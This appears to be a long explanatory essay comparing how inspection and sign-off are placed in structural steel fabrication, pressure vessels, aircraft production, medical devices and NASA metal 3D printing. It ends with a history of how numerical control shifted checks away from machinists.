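Section 1704.2.5 of the International Building Code requires special inspection in the shop while the fabricator is making structural parts. Section 1704.2.5.1 waives this requirement for an approved fabricator. Under the wording the Houston Permitting Center reproduces, approval depends on a review of the shop's written fabrication procedures and quality control manuals, and on periodic audits by the building official or an agency the official has approved.

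Only the building official, not the engineer of record or AISC, can approve the fabricator. When the work is finished, the fabricator signs a certificate that it followed the approved construction documents. On one municipal form, the Town of Clifton Park's *Fabricator's Certificate of Compliance*, the fabricator also gives the date of the shop's last audit. The building official therefore receives the fabricator's own statement instead of an outside inspector's report on the steel.

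Under Chapter N, the official can waive the outside inspector's visual checks, but the ultrasonic testing must still be done. With the official's approval, the fabricator's own staff may do that testing, and the outside agency then reviews their reports. The waiver applies only to work in the shop, so it doesn't cover inspection of bolting and welding on site, although a similar arrangement is available to approved erectors under Chapter N.

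A separate exception requires no audit. According to WABO, it applies when a shop fabricates steel without any heating and gives the building official a detailed fabrication procedure. A shop that only saws and drills beams could qualify. Sawing and drilling are also among the easiest operations to automate, so the code already requires no outside inspector in the shop for some machine-made pieces.

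Local practice varies. Ohio Administrative Code (2017) accepted audits by a trade association's certification program if the state building board recognized it. Los Angeles licenses fabricators itself, and LADBS's *Supplementary Rules and Regulations Governing Fabricators of High Strength Structural Steel* requires those that work with high-strength steel to have a separate quality control group. HCAI does not approve fabricators, so an outside inspector must inspect the steel for California hospitals. HCAI also bars the Chapter N option that lets the fabricator's and outside inspectors coordinate so that one party does both inspections.

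### What AISC certification examines

Many fabricators seek approval through AISC's certification program. An auditor reviews the shop's documents, then visits to check whether its daily operations match them. The shop must correct any deficiencies before AISC decides whether to certify it. A new edition of the certification standard took effect in February 2026, and AISC's *Updated Standard for Certification Programs (207-25)* (2025) describes it as less than a complete overhaul.

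Much of the program concerns management, according to the audit guide to the previous edition. AISC requires senior managers to set measurable quality goals and to review the number and severity of faults at least once a year. The person in charge of quality must report directly to these managers. The shop needs written procedures that say who does each task and what records they keep. It must also be able to show that current drawings reach the people who use them.

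Under the guide, a qualified checker must go over each shop drawing before the fabricator submits it for approval, and the records must include the checker's name. The checker confirms the geometry, connections, materials and welding symbols, and makes sure that the detailer hasn't left out any steel. A certified shop can use software to produce the drawings, but it must have a procedure that identifies which data, formulas and other output somebody checks to make sure the software is working correctly.

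The annual audit visit takes one or two days, according to AISC (2010). Auditors can do some of the work by video call. If a shop has not yet met a new requirement, the auditor notes it and issues a formal demand for correction only if the shop still has not met it at the next audit.

AISC describes Quality Management Company, the program's only auditor, as independent. Under AISC (2025), a group of AISC staff decides whether to certify a company, and appeals go to AISC's president, vice president of certification and general counsel. AISC is the steel industry's trade association as well as its standards body. It is harder for a fabricator's boss to pressure these auditors than to pressure an employee, but the program is less separate from the industry than a city inspector would be.

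In Washington State, AISC-certified plants can also apply to test welders for WABO certification (WABO, 2023). A certified plant with both approvals could test its own welders, inspect their work and, if the building official agreed, run the ultrasonic tests.

### The argument over the waiver

The rationale for the waiver is that good procedures prevent bad work, while inspection only finds it afterwards. An outside inspector sees some of the welding on one project, whereas an auditor examines how the shop trains its welders, controls its materials and corrects its mistakes, which affects every project. Modern Steel Construction (2013) argues that written procedures and qualified workers also make the results more consistent, so inspectors can concentrate where they are most useful.

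The same article quotes a project specification that told bidders without AISC certification to add $3,000 to their price for an outside agency to examine their shop. Charles Carter, the AISC chief structural engineer who wrote the article, took this as evidence that certification saves work that somebody would otherwise have to do. He concluded that a certified fabricator qualifies for the waiver.

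F&R (2026) disputes that. It says the building official can consider certification, but the shop must still submit its audit reports and the official must still decide whether to approve it. The firm complains that people often skip this process, with engineers approving shops they have no authority to approve and officials approving shops without reviewing an audit. Sometimes an inspector first visits the shop after the steel has left, when much of it may already be standing. F&R says that large amounts of steel come from shops that no building official has approved, and that makers of prefabricated metal buildings often ship full-penetration welds without the required ultrasonic testing.

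F&R sells inspections, so it gains if more shops need them, and it gives no figures for how often any of this happens. AISC has the opposite interest, and its articles don't compare defects in certified and uncertified shops. The complaint about skipped approvals is still plausible, because you can't tell from the steel whether anyone reviewed the audit. If a building official assumes that AISC has checked the shop, and AISC assumes that the official will look at its findings, outside inspection can be dropped without anyone having decided that the shop doesn't need it.

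Even when everybody follows the process, the waiver changes what the outside check can catch. An auditor may notice that a shop's welding machines are out of calibration, which an inspector looking at one beam might miss. But the auditor probably isn't there when a welder makes a bad joint on a particular column. The fabricator's inspector has to catch that, and he works for the company that wants to ship the column. Under one local code hosted by American Legal Publishing, the building official has a blunter remedy, which is to revoke the shop's approval, but can use it only after finding that the shop's work broke the rules.

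### Europe's compulsory audit

In the United States, a fabricator can be exempted from outside inspection by passing an audit, but in the European Union it must pass one before it can sell structural steel components. Certification under the first part of the governing standard, EN 1090, has been compulsory there since July 2014.

The certificate covers what the standard calls factory production control: the fabricator's written procedures, trained staff, maintained equipment, and routine checks and records. A notified body, an organization that a national government has authorized to assess manufacturers, inspects the factory and its controls before issuing the certificate and returns at intervals to check that the controls still work. The fabricator checks its own products, signs a declaration of their performance and puts the CE mark on them. The notified body does not inspect each beam,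 so the mark is the manufacturer's own statement backed by an audit, much like the American certificate of compliance.

EN 1090 also varies the amount of checking more explicitly than Chapter N does. The designer assigns the structure, or part of it, to one of four execution classes, mainly according to how serious a failure would be and whether the loads are steady or repeated. EXC1 suits structures such as simple farm buildings, EXC2 covers many ordinary buildings, and EXC4 is for structures whose failure would have extreme consequences. Higher classes have stricter rules on tracing materials, supervising welders and testing welds. From EXC2 upwards, the fabricator must have a welding coordinator with enough technical knowledge to take responsibility for the welding.

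All welds get a visual inspection. For highly stressed butt welds with the load pulling across them, the 2008 edition of the standard's technical rules for steel also required ultrasonic or similar testing of 10 percent in EXC2, 20 percent in EXC3 and 100 percent in EXC4. The fabricator had to double the usual percentage, up to a maximum of 100, for the first five joints made with a new welding procedure. Chapter N instead adjusts testing to each welder's record. The European rule suits robots better because a wrong setting will spoil every weld a robot makes, regardless of who is operating it.

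In Europe, EN 1090 does not require outside inspection by default, so a fabricator with a valid certificate may deliver a beam that nobody outside the company has examined. The owner can still hire an outside inspector for a particular project, and the designer can require one in the specification.

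## How do the codes for pressure vessels, aircraft and other products place their checks?

An American boiler maker can't sell its product without an outside inspection, but a European steel fabricator can, and so can many companies that make aircraft engine parts. The codes differ over who must sign for a product, when they sign and how independent they are of the maker. They also differ over whether the signature covers the finished part or the process that made it, which matters more once machines do the work.

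### Pressure vessels

A pressure vessel is a closed container, such as a boiler drum or a gas tank, that can burst violently if it is too weak. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first boiler code in 1915, after a series of fatal explosions. It now reissues the *Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* every two years, most recently in 2025, and most US states give it legal force.

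The code relies on an Authorized Inspector. Under the boiler rules reproduced by the Wisconsin Legislature, the inspector must have passed a written examination and work for an ASME-accredited inspection agency. The agency can be part of a state, city or Canadian provincial government, or an insurance company allowed to insure boilers.

According to *The Role of the Authorized Inspector (the original AI)*, an explainer by the fabricator Ward Vessel and Exchanger, the inspector reviews the drawings and strength calculations before fabrication starts, then sets the hold points. Common hold points are a check of how the parts fit before certain welds and an inspection of the welds from inside the vessel. Later the inspector reviews the X-rays and watches the pressure test.

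The shop has to give the inspector enough information to choose these hold points. In its guide for teams that review shops seeking certification, ASME (2022) asks them to confirm that the inspector receives the shop's process sheets before work begins. Because the inspector chooses the hold points, they can vary from one vessel to the next, unlike the standard task list for structural steel.

In the pressure test, the shop usually fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure above the level expected in service, often to 1.3 times the vessel's rated maximum. Water barely compresses, so a vessel that fails the test releases far less energy than one full of gas would. Steel shops do not overload each floor beam in a similar test before shipping it. The pressure test can expose a serious weakness even if the maker and the inspector both missed the same mistake in the calculations. It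 reveals much less about small cracks that will grow over years of use, which is one reason the inspector also looks at X-rays.

At the end, the manufacturer certifies on a data report that the vessel meets the code, and the inspector signs a separate statement on the same form. The shop can't apply the ASME stamp until all the required inspections are complete. A guide from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors (2026) also bars anyone from describing a product as ASME certified unless its manufacturer is ASME certified. An inspector who withholds a signature can therefore leave the shop with a vessel that is very hard to sell.

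The inspector is mostly independent of the shop, but the fabricator hires the inspector's agency, which could in principle lose business by being strict. In Washington State, by contrast, the special inspectors who check structural steel may not work for the contractor. The pressure vessel inspector's own job doesn't depend on the fabricator, however, and the National Board, whose members are the chief boiler inspectors of states and provinces, commissions each inspector. The code also makes exceptions, such as for boiler safety valves, where it relies on a "Certified Individual" whom the valve maker qualifies.

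### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves the design and building of an aircraft. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows a company to manufacture that design under an approved quality system, and an airworthiness certificate covers one individual aircraft.

Before the FAA approves a design, somebody has to do a conformity inspection to confirm that the parts used in the tests match the drawings. If the wing in a strength test is thicker than the one on the drawings, the test doesn't show that a wing built to the drawings is strong enough.

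For aircraft, the company applying for approval checks its work before the FAA does. It must make the inspections needed to determine that its materials and parts conform to the design (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). It must also give the FAA a statement of conformity for each aircraft or part it presents for testing (eCFR, *§ 21.53 Statement of conformity*). The FAA can then make any inspection it considers necessary (eCFR, *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests*, current in August 2026).

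The FAA can delegate inspections instead of sending its own inspector. An order from the FAA (2002) allowed a company and the agency to agree in advance that one of the company's designees would request a conformity inspection and another would carry it out, with no FAA office reviewing the request first. The FAA authorizes these designees, but the company often pays their salaries. The FAA can also delegate to a whole company through an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets the company's employees make findings on the agency's behalf.

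Once production starts, the company does most of the checking through its quality system. The FAA's advisory circular *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (2015) describes the 15 elements such a system must contain. They include control of design data, inspection, calibration of gauges, handling of defective parts and feedback from aircraft in service. The company must also name an accountable manager with authority over all production operations, so the FAA can hold one person responsible for the system, although that manager may never see a particular part.

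The circular also explains a change that let companies issue their own release documents for new engines, propellers and parts. The company selects, trains and, if necessary, removes the people who sign. It can still ask the FAA for approval. For a complete aircraft, a designated manufacturing inspection representative can issue the original airworthiness certificate under FAA supervision (archived FAA page, *Designated Manufacturing Inspection Representative (DMIR)*).

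So most of the people who check an aircraft part work for the company that made it. The circular's standard for the staff who control production software is "functional independence", meaning they can make objective judgments but may still work for the company. The FAA mainly supervises the system, though it can also inspect the factory and its products and witness tests, including at suppliers, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.141 Issuance* (2013) and neighboring sections.

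The emphasis on procedures has grown over time. The agency's 1971 guidance described an effective quality system as one with enough well-qualified inspectors and with inspection stations covering each stage of production, though it already discussed statistical sampling (FAA, 1971). The inspection section of the 2015 circular covers procedures, test equipment and sampling plans, and doesn't mention how many inspectors a factory needs.

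### First article inspection

Aerospace companies usually add another check, the first article inspection, under the standard AS9102 (current revision C, 2023). The FAA's 15 elements don't include this inspection by name, and it normally becomes binding through a customer's contract.

Suppose a supplier is about to machine 500 brackets. It first makes one or a few with the production tools and program. An inspector numbers every requirement on the drawing, measures every dimension and records each result against its number. The inspector also confirms that the material, heat treatment and any required tests match the design. After that, the supplier may check only some dimensions on some of the remaining brackets.

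The inspection is good at finding errors that would repeat on every part, such as a hole that the programmer put in the wrong place. It won't reveal that a drill will be worn out by bracket 300. Like any check against a drawing, it can also pass a part that was made exactly to a bad design.

The supplier has to repeat the inspection, at least for the affected features, after a two-year gap in production or a change such as a new design, factory, material, tool or manufacturing process. A change to the numerical control program also requires a repeat if it could affect the part's form, fit or function. If an AI system wrote a new program for every bracket, every bracket would in effect be a first article, and the supplier would lose most of the savings from checking fewer parts.

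### Medical devices

A first article inspection works when inspectors can measure what matters, but for many medical products they can't do that without ruining the product. Testing the strength of a sterile pouch's seal means pulling it apart, and checking whether the contents are sterile means opening the package.

The former wording of a long-standing US legal rule, quoted in *Validation vs. Verification of Medical Devices*, required a manufacturer to validate a process if later inspection and testing could not fully verify its results. Validating a process means showing in advance, with evidence, that it consistently gives the right result. A company typically checks that the equipment is properly installed, runs it at the limits of its permitted settings, and then makes several batches under normal conditions.

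The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced that regulation on February 2, 2026. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) incorporates the international standard ISO 13485:2016, and the validation rule is now in clause 7.5.6 of that standard. The new wording is a little broader because it applies both when the manufacturer can't verify the output and when it could but doesn't. A company that stops inspecting a feature may therefore have to validate the process that produces it. Neither the steel code nor the FAA circular states this trade-off between inspection and validation as explicitly.

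CNC Optimizations, a machining website, gives examples from implants. A shop can verify the dimensions of every part by measuring them. But measuring the integrity of the metal just below the surface of a titanium hip stem would damage the stem, so the shop has to validate the machining instead.

Testing a few finished products is a weak substitute. If 1 percent of pouch seals are bad and the company pulls apart 30 pouches, the chance that it finds no bad ones is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, it would have to destroy 299 pouches. Doing that for every batch would cost more than finding out which temperatures and pressures give good seals, then keeping the machine within those limits.

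The manufacturer's own staff approve the validation, and no outside inspector has to sign for each batch. FDA investigators visit the company and examine its records, using an inspection program that also took effect on February 2, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). *Validation vs. Verification of Medical Devices* reports one case in which they found that a Taiwanese manufacturer had no validation documents. On a short visit, an investigator can find missing documents more easily than judge whether the company tested the right things.

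### Metal 3D printing

In the most common kind of metal 3D printing, a laser melts a thin layer of metal powder, the machine spreads another layer on top, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. The machine makes the material and the shape at once. A pore or a patch of unmelted powder can end up deep inside a part with internal channels that no probe can reach.

NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (NASA-STD-6030, 2021) therefore requires the maker to qualify the process before making flight parts. A qualified process is a specific combination of powder, machine, build settings and treatment after printing, such as heating the part under high pressure to close pores. Each qualification covers one machine, identified by serial number. A second machine of the same type needs its own qualification, but with fewer tests if its powder, print head, layer thickness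 and treatment after printing match the first machine's. If a machine has four lasers, the maker must qualify each laser separately.

To qualify the process, the maker prints a standard set of samples, cuts some open and examines them at 50 times magnification or more. For laser printing, NASA's examples of harmful defects include a pore wider than a tenth of a millimeter. The maker tests other samples for strength, fatigue and resistance to cracking. The settings then stay fixed, and the maker records a cryptographic hash of the settings file, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

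NASA still requires checks on each build. The machine prints test specimens alongside the part, and technicians later break them. For the two more critical classes of metal part, a build that the maker evaluates individually needs at least six specimens for tensile tests, which pull them apart. Engineers compare the results with the statistical spread of earlier ones to detect any decline in the metal's strength before it falls below the minimum.

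The specimens are useful because damp powder or a weak laser should affect them as well as the part. But a brief fault in one corner of the build may affect the part and miss all six specimens, and NASA warns that the specimens can't be relied on to show local or intermittent problems. So the maker also has to scan, measure and often load-test the part. Before production, it must give NASA a written argument for why the part is sound, and identify any region that relies on process control alone because it can't be inspected.

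People sign at two main points before production. First, NASA approves a production plan for each part. Then specialists in design, structures, materials, production and quality review a trial part and the complete process, and record any dissenting opinions. The organization responsible for the part's engineering, usually a NASA supplier, chairs this review and gives the final approval. A NASA materials representative or delegate must attend the review for parts in the two most demanding categories. The outside check comes from the customer, who will fly the part. In most cases, NASA expects someone else to accept the finished part.

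### Why the check moves to the process

The device rule and the NASA standard rest on the same reasoning. If nobody can see a defect in the finished part, the maker has to show beforehand that the process doesn't produce it. For the same reason, welding codes require a shop to test a welding procedure before using it.

Test samples are evidence about the product only if the process stays the same. A hundred good samples from last month are relevant to today's part because the same machine made both, with the same powder and settings. If somebody changes the laser, those samples are no longer evidence about the parts the machine makes. A changed process is less of a problem with ordinary inspection, because the inspector examines the product itself.

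Moving the check also replaces the inspector who could reject an individual part with engineers who approve a process, often weeks earlier. Their decision affects many more parts, so they can justify spending more time on it, but a mistake will also affect more parts.

### What reopens a qualification

The companion standard, NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Equipment and Facility Control* (2021), has the most detailed list of triggers. NASA revalidated it without changes on January 7, 2026. A printer loses its qualification if somebody updates its software or firmware, moves it, changes its setup, or repairs or replaces a critical component. It also loses its qualification if its controls have an unresolved fault or if any other event could credibly alter its performance. The maker must post the printer's status on the machine so that an operator can see it before starting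 a build.

To restore the qualification, the maker resolves the cause, confirms the calibration, tests the process again and logs the events. If the machine has several qualified processes, the maker needs to retest only one of them. A new powder specification, however, creates a new process that needs its own qualification.

The maker must also calibrate the optical system at least every 90 days and everything else at least every 180. If a measurement is out of tolerance, the maker must record a possible defect for every part the machine has made since the last calibration. A bad calibration can therefore cast doubt on three months of production, rather than on the single weld an inspector would mark as bad.

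The other regimes leave more to judgment. As with structural steel, a shop under ASME's rules must requalify a welding procedure if it changes an essential variable too much. ISO 13485 tells device makers to set their own criteria for revalidation. Under the aviation rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 21.150 Changes in quality system*, a manufacturer must immediately notify the FAA in writing of any quality-system change that may affect inspection, conformity or airworthiness. The manufacturer has to decide whether a software update is such a change.

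### Controllers that keep changing

None of these documents gives a test that a continuously learning controller could pass. NASA-STD-6030 comes closest to addressing the subject, but it excludes machines that adjust their settings during a build in response to sensors, unless NASA approves an exception. This already matters in practice because printers that melt powder with an electron beam commonly work this way. The standard also excludes software that predicts some region will get too hot and changes the settings before the build.

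NASA's reason is that the maker would also have to qualify the adaptive algorithm. With fixed settings, the maker can test the extremes of a known range. An adaptive algorithm responds to its inputs, so it can produce a different sequence of settings for every part, and one that also learns may respond differently to the same part a week later.

NASA does not regulate how the maker finds its settings. An AI system could run thousands of simulations and recommend a laser power, but the maker would still have to freeze that value and qualify it, much as it would a value chosen by a person.

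For adaptive machines, NASA suggests establishing the quality of each part design separately, because qualifying the general process no longer assures it. Much of the checking then moves from the process back to the part. This is awkward for parts that nobody can fully inspect, which are the reason NASA qualifies processes.

A controller that learns offline and gets an update every Monday is easier to fit into the rules, but on a NASA-qualified printer, each update would suspend production until the maker had tested the process again. ISO 13485 is more flexible. It requires companies to validate production software before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. A company could presumably justify a short test for a small update, but it would need to show that the update was small. That could be difficult, because changing a few numbers in a neural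 network can have effects that are hard to predict from the numbers.

The FAA circular covers software that accepts parts. If a company uses a version that it has not formally released, it should treat the parts as nonconforming and normally hold them until it approves the software, even if it could recall them later. So if a camera system received a new model overnight, the parts it passed in the morning would have to wait. The company's software quality group makes the final decision on releasing the software. A person still gives approval, but for a version of the software, so one signature may cover thousands of parts that no person has looked at.

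| Regime and current edition | Who signs, and when | Independence from the maker | What reopens the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure vessels: ASME code, 2025 | Maker and Authorized Inspector, after the hold points and pressure test | Inspector works for an outside agency that the maker hires | Change to an essential welding variable |
| Aircraft production: 14 CFR Part 21, current in 2026 | Company staff or the FAA for parts; FAA or a designee for each aircraft | Often company employees, under FAA supervision | Manufacturer reports changes that may affect inspection, conformity or airworthiness |
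| First article inspection: AS9102C, 2023 | Maker, on the first production parts | Usually company staff; the customer may review | New design, process, material or machine program; two-year gap |
| Medical devices: 21 CFR Part 820, February 2026, with ISO 13485:2016 | Maker, when it validates the process | Company staff; FDA inspects the company | Process or software changes, under the maker's own criteria |
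| Metal 3D printing: NASA-STD-6030, 2021, and NASA-STD-6033, revalidated January 2026 | NASA on the production plan; responsible engineering organization before production | Engineering organization is usually a supplier; NASA is the customer | New powder specification or machine; software update, move or critical repair |

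## What did numerical control change about checking?

Most of the checks described so far leave a signature or a test record. A machinist cutting a part by hand makes dozens more as he works, and these leave neither. In the 1950s, numerical control (NC), which runs a machine tool from coded instructions, began to separate these checks from the cutting. Programmers, inspectors and later software took over some of them, but operators kept others, sometimes against the wishes of the managers who had bought the machines.

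### What a machinist checked

Suppose a machinist in 1948 has to make a stepped steel shaft from a drawing, using a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool. According to Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity*, machinists determined part dimensions, chose the cutting tools and the most efficient speeds and feeds (a feed is how fast the tool advances along the metal), and knew whom to ask when they needed more information. If the step lengths on the drawing add up to more than the shaft's total length, he will probably notice, because he has to add them up before he can cut.

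The machinist clamps the bar and checks that it spins without wobbling. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history of machine tool automation first published in 1984, describes the machinist's hands, ears and eyes as the machine's feedback control. A change in the sound may mean that the tool is chattering against the metal, so he slows the feed. He leaves a little extra metal on the early passes, stops to measure, and removes the rest only when he knows how much is left.

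The machinist can't skip measuring, because both the part and the tool can change shape during cutting. A casting can bend slightly under its clamps and spring back afterwards, so a surface he cut flat becomes curved. A tool wears down too gradually to see, until a slot comes out half a thousandth of an inch too narrow.

In 1950 the Arma Corporation demonstrated a lathe that ran from a paper tape and made a part in four minutes. A skilled machinist took thirty minutes to make the same part, and spent some of that time consulting the blueprint and measuring.

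The machinist's checks were not independent of his cutting. If he misread a dimension, he would cut to the wrong size and then check the part against the same wrong size, so shops still needed inspectors.

Factories had been moving some of this judgment away from the machine since the nineteenth century. A toolmaker could build a jig that guided the drill to the right place, and a less skilled operator could then drill thousands of identical parts. But jigs were expensive, and most metalworking jobs were for batches too small to justify the expense, so shops still depended on machinists for those jobs.

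### Recording the machinist

In 1947, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback, a way to automate small-batch production. Someone made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions. Playing back the tape repeated those motions to within a thousandth of an inch. A Canadian inventor, Eric Leaver, demonstrated a very similar system the same year.

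With record-playback, a machinist could program the machine by making the first part himself, with all his usual checks. The engineers could then erase his mistakes from the tape, along with the pauses when he measured the part or looked at the blueprint. Later parts therefore relied on the checks he had made on the first, even though the next casting might be rougher, the shop warmer or the tool more worn. Noble, who admires the system, concedes that its promoters underestimated this problem. Lawrence Peaslee, a GE engineer, thought it an advantage that the tape captured the machinist's unconscious adjustments for wear. But an adjustment that suited a worn tool would spoil the cut if the operator had just fitted a sharp one.

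### Replacing the machinist's motions with numbers

Numerical control started from the drawing. John Parsons, a manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades in Traverse City, Michigan, received the outline of one blade component as a list of 17 points, which his workers had to join with a drafting curve. His engineer Frank Stulen used punched-card calculators to produce 200 points instead. One worker read out the numbers while two others each moved the machine along one axis. Parsons wanted to connect the cards directly to the machine.

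The Air Force funded the idea in 1949, and Parsons brought in the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had built motorized gun turrets during the war. MIT's engineers had the cutter travel in straight lines between points instead of plunging into the metal at each one. They then made their own contract with the Air Force, shutting Parsons out. In September 1952 they demonstrated a milling machine that followed a punched tape along three axes, with 250 vacuum tubes and 175 relays in its controls.

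Sensors on the motors and the machine measured how far each axis had moved, and the controls corrected any difference from the tape's instructions. This feedback was much faster and more precise than a machinist's, but it measured only the machine's position and did not check the size of the part.

Suppose a programmer wants a round boss with a radius of 2 inches and plans to use a half-inch cutter. The cutter's center has to stay a quarter of an inch outside the boss, so it follows a circle with a radius of 2.25 inches. If the operator fits a 5/8-inch cutter by mistake, its edge reaches in to 2.25 − 0.3125 = 1.9375 inches, and the boss's radius comes out a sixteenth of an inch too small. The sensors register no error, because the cutter's center went exactly where the tape sent it. A machinist working by hand would have measured the boss before the last pass.

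Some cheaper machines later dropped even the check on position. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) explains that Japanese manufacturers in the 1960s left out the costly position sensors and assumed that the tool had moved as commanded. These machines were not precise enough for aircraft at first, but they suited many other industries.

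Writing the tapes was slow because somebody, soon known as a part programmer, had to calculate and encode every point. In 1956 the Air Force agreed to pay for a programming language, and a team under Douglas Ross at MIT developed APT, short for Automatically Programmed Tool. The programmer defined the lines and circles on the drawing and described how the cutter should travel along them. A computer then worked out the cutter's offset and the points in between.

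The spacing of those points determines how accurate a curve can be, because the machine cuts a straight line from one to the next. For points a distance s apart on a curve of radius R, the line strays from the curve by about s²/8R. On a 10-inch radius, points an inch apart give an error of 0.0125 inch, and points a tenth of an inch apart give about 0.0001 inch. APT took over this arithmetic, which removed a large source of mistakes, but it could not detect that a programmer had typed 10 inches for a radius the drawing gave as 11.

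### Why companies chose numerical control

By the early 1950s, GE had shelved record-playback in its original form and turned to NC. Noble argues that companies preferred NC partly because it took control of production away from machinists and their unions. NC also appealed to the Air Force, which wanted uniform production, and to the engineers, who enjoyed the mathematics.

Some of his best evidence comes from GE's own staff. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, told him that "with record-playback, the control of the machine remains with the machinist," including control of speeds, cuts and output. GE had already designed an automatic grinding machine for Bethlehem Steel, which complained that its operators decided among themselves how many rolls to finish in a day.

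Noble also describes a system that left programming to workers on the shop floor. F. P. Caruthers's Specialmatic, which was on show in 1960 but sold poorly, used prepunched steel keys, one for each machine function. The operator put the keys into a drum in the order the part required and adjusted the speeds and feeds with dials while listening to the cut. An engineer at the Gisholt Machine Tool Company listed among the system's "unfavorable features" that the set-up man and the operator kept these decisions.

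Other writers put more weight on the parts themselves. Jet engines made combat aircraft faster, which increased the stress on their frames. East Tennessee State University's *Numerical Control Programming* explains that the structural members therefore became more complex in shape and more expensive to machine. Boustan and colleagues add that the helicopter rotor components needed more precision than even skilled operators could readily achieve. Record-playback was little help with a part that nobody could make by hand.

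Noble replies that the need for such parts was a choice. The Soviet air force put bigger engines in simpler aircraft. By his figures, the MiG-19 had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for the American F-86, so Soviet designers had less need to shave metal off the frame. His point about aircraft policy is fair, but a manufacturer with an Air Force contract still had to make the parts on the drawing.

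Noble's own interviews show that record-playback also had ordinary commercial problems. It added recording errors to playback errors, its 200 or so vacuum tubes frightened customers, and because GE sold it only to machine tool builders, many small shops never heard of it.

The first NC machines were too expensive for most companies, and early buyers were mainly aircraft firms that could pass the cost on to the government. Other companies began buying them after cheaper Japanese machines appeared and the microprocessors of the mid-1970s turned NC into computer numerical control (CNC). Boustan and colleagues found that the industries most exposed to CNC between 1970 and 2010 raised their labor productivity and cut production jobs, but that union members lost fewer jobs than other workers. If the machines were meant to break unions, they didn't work very well, although union members may have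 lost fewer jobs simply because their employers adopted the machines more slowly.

Whether NC made the average job less skilled is also in dispute. Keefe (1991) followed 57 machining jobs in the US machinery industry and found that thirty years of NC had reduced average skill by about 1 percent or not at all, depending on the measure. B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote to The New York Review of Books in 1984 that most NC machines were in small job shops, and that he had never seen NC succeed there without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, whose review of Noble's book had prompted the letter, thought that Noble had overstated the loss of skill but doubted Kuttner's numbers. A 1983 survey found that 60 percent of NC equipment was in plants with more than 100 employees.

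The need for complex aircraft parts seems to be the better explanation for NC's funding. Noble's evidence is stronger on how large companies then used it. The Specialmatic suggests that they had no technical need to move the planning of simple parts off the shop floor. Keefe's finding doesn't settle how companies used NC, because a shop can keep the same average skill while moving the authority to change a cut from the operator to an office.

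### Proving the program

With numerical control, the part programmer became the one who read the drawing closely. He had to turn every dimension into an instruction, so he was at least as likely as a machinist to notice that the lengths did not add up. But he worked at a desk, where he could not hear the cut and had to anticipate every clamp, tool change and hard spot in the metal.

Shops therefore had to prove each new program before they trusted it. Typically, a second person first reads the program or plots the tool's path on paper. The operator then does a dry run, running the machine with no metal in place or with the tool safely above it. Next, the operator cuts one part slowly, sometimes in wax or foam, with a hand near the stop button. An inspector measures the part, the programmer corrects the program, and they try again. First article inspection is the formal version of that measurement.

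Like first article inspection, proving does little about wear, heat or a bad casting later in the job. Shops have since added three methods that address some of these problems.

Toolpath simulation replaces much of the dry run. Software starts with a digital block of metal, subtracts everything the cutter would pass through, and compares what remains with the design. It can find a gouge or a collision without risking a machine. But it simulates only the setup that somebody has entered, so if the operator puts a clamp where the programmer did not expect one, the real cutter will hit a clamp that was missing from the simulation.

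Probing restores some of the machinist's measuring. The machine swaps its cutter for a touch-sensitive probe, which it uses to locate the part's edges and adjust the program to match, or to measure a bore before the last pass. But because the same machine cuts and measures, an error in the machine can affect both. If one of its axes travels 10.002 inches when the controls register 10, a 10-inch part will come out 0.002 inch too long, and the probe will still measure it as 10 inches. Heat causes a similar error. A 20-inch aluminum part that is 10°C too warm is nearly 0.005 inch longer than it will be when it cools. A shop can avoid both errors by measuring the part again on a different machine in a cool room.

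Statistical process control, which is older than NC, detects drift. The shop measures a sample of parts and plots the results on a chart, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, only about 0.3 percent of points from a steady process will fall outside the limits, so a point outside them is a good reason to stop and check the process.

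The chart is slow to reveal small changes. If a worn tool shifts a bore by one standard deviation, each measurement has about a 2.3 percent chance of crossing the limit, so the shop needs 44 measurements on average to notice. Plotting the average of four parts at a time raises the chance to 16 percent, and the shop notices after about six samples, or 25 parts. Neither chart will reveal a single bad part that nobody measured, whereas a machinist working by hand measured every part he made.

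The need for programmers to read the drawing was also temporary. In the 1960s, General Motors and Lockheed began to link computer drafting systems to their machine tools. Like a detailer who starts from the engineer's model, a programmer who generates a toolpath from the designer's model no longer has to read each dimension. AI systems that write part programs further reduce the need for a programmer to read the design.

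### What the operator kept

The operator of an NC machine kept two important controls. The emergency stop halts everything, and the feed override, usually a dial, slows or speeds up the programmed feed without changing the program.

John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, told his union's newspaper in 1967 that he stood with both hands at the controls, ready to shut the machine down. Employers often described the job as little more than loading and unloading. One tape with 80 positions skipped from the 39th to the 41st. Getting a new tape would have taken about two hours, so Glavin put in the missing step himself. Another time, the programmer had programmed the table to move sideways while a two-inch drill was seven inches deep in the metal. The drill flew fifty feet across the shop and knocked off a helper's hat. After that, Glavin made sure he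 could read the tapes.

Noble reports that operators at other plants also learned to read tapes to anticipate the programmer's errors. A man who installed punch presses watched one operator correct a tape by punching new holes and filling the wrong ones with paper dots from the trash. A machinist at Boeing said that without the overrides, all the parts would be scrap.

These are anecdotes, mostly from people with an interest in showing that operators mattered, and Noble gives no count of how many faulty programs operators caught. Managers' behavior partly supports them. Several companies that had planned to use cheaper labor on NC machines ended up paying for skilled operators, because mistakes on expensive equipment cost too much.

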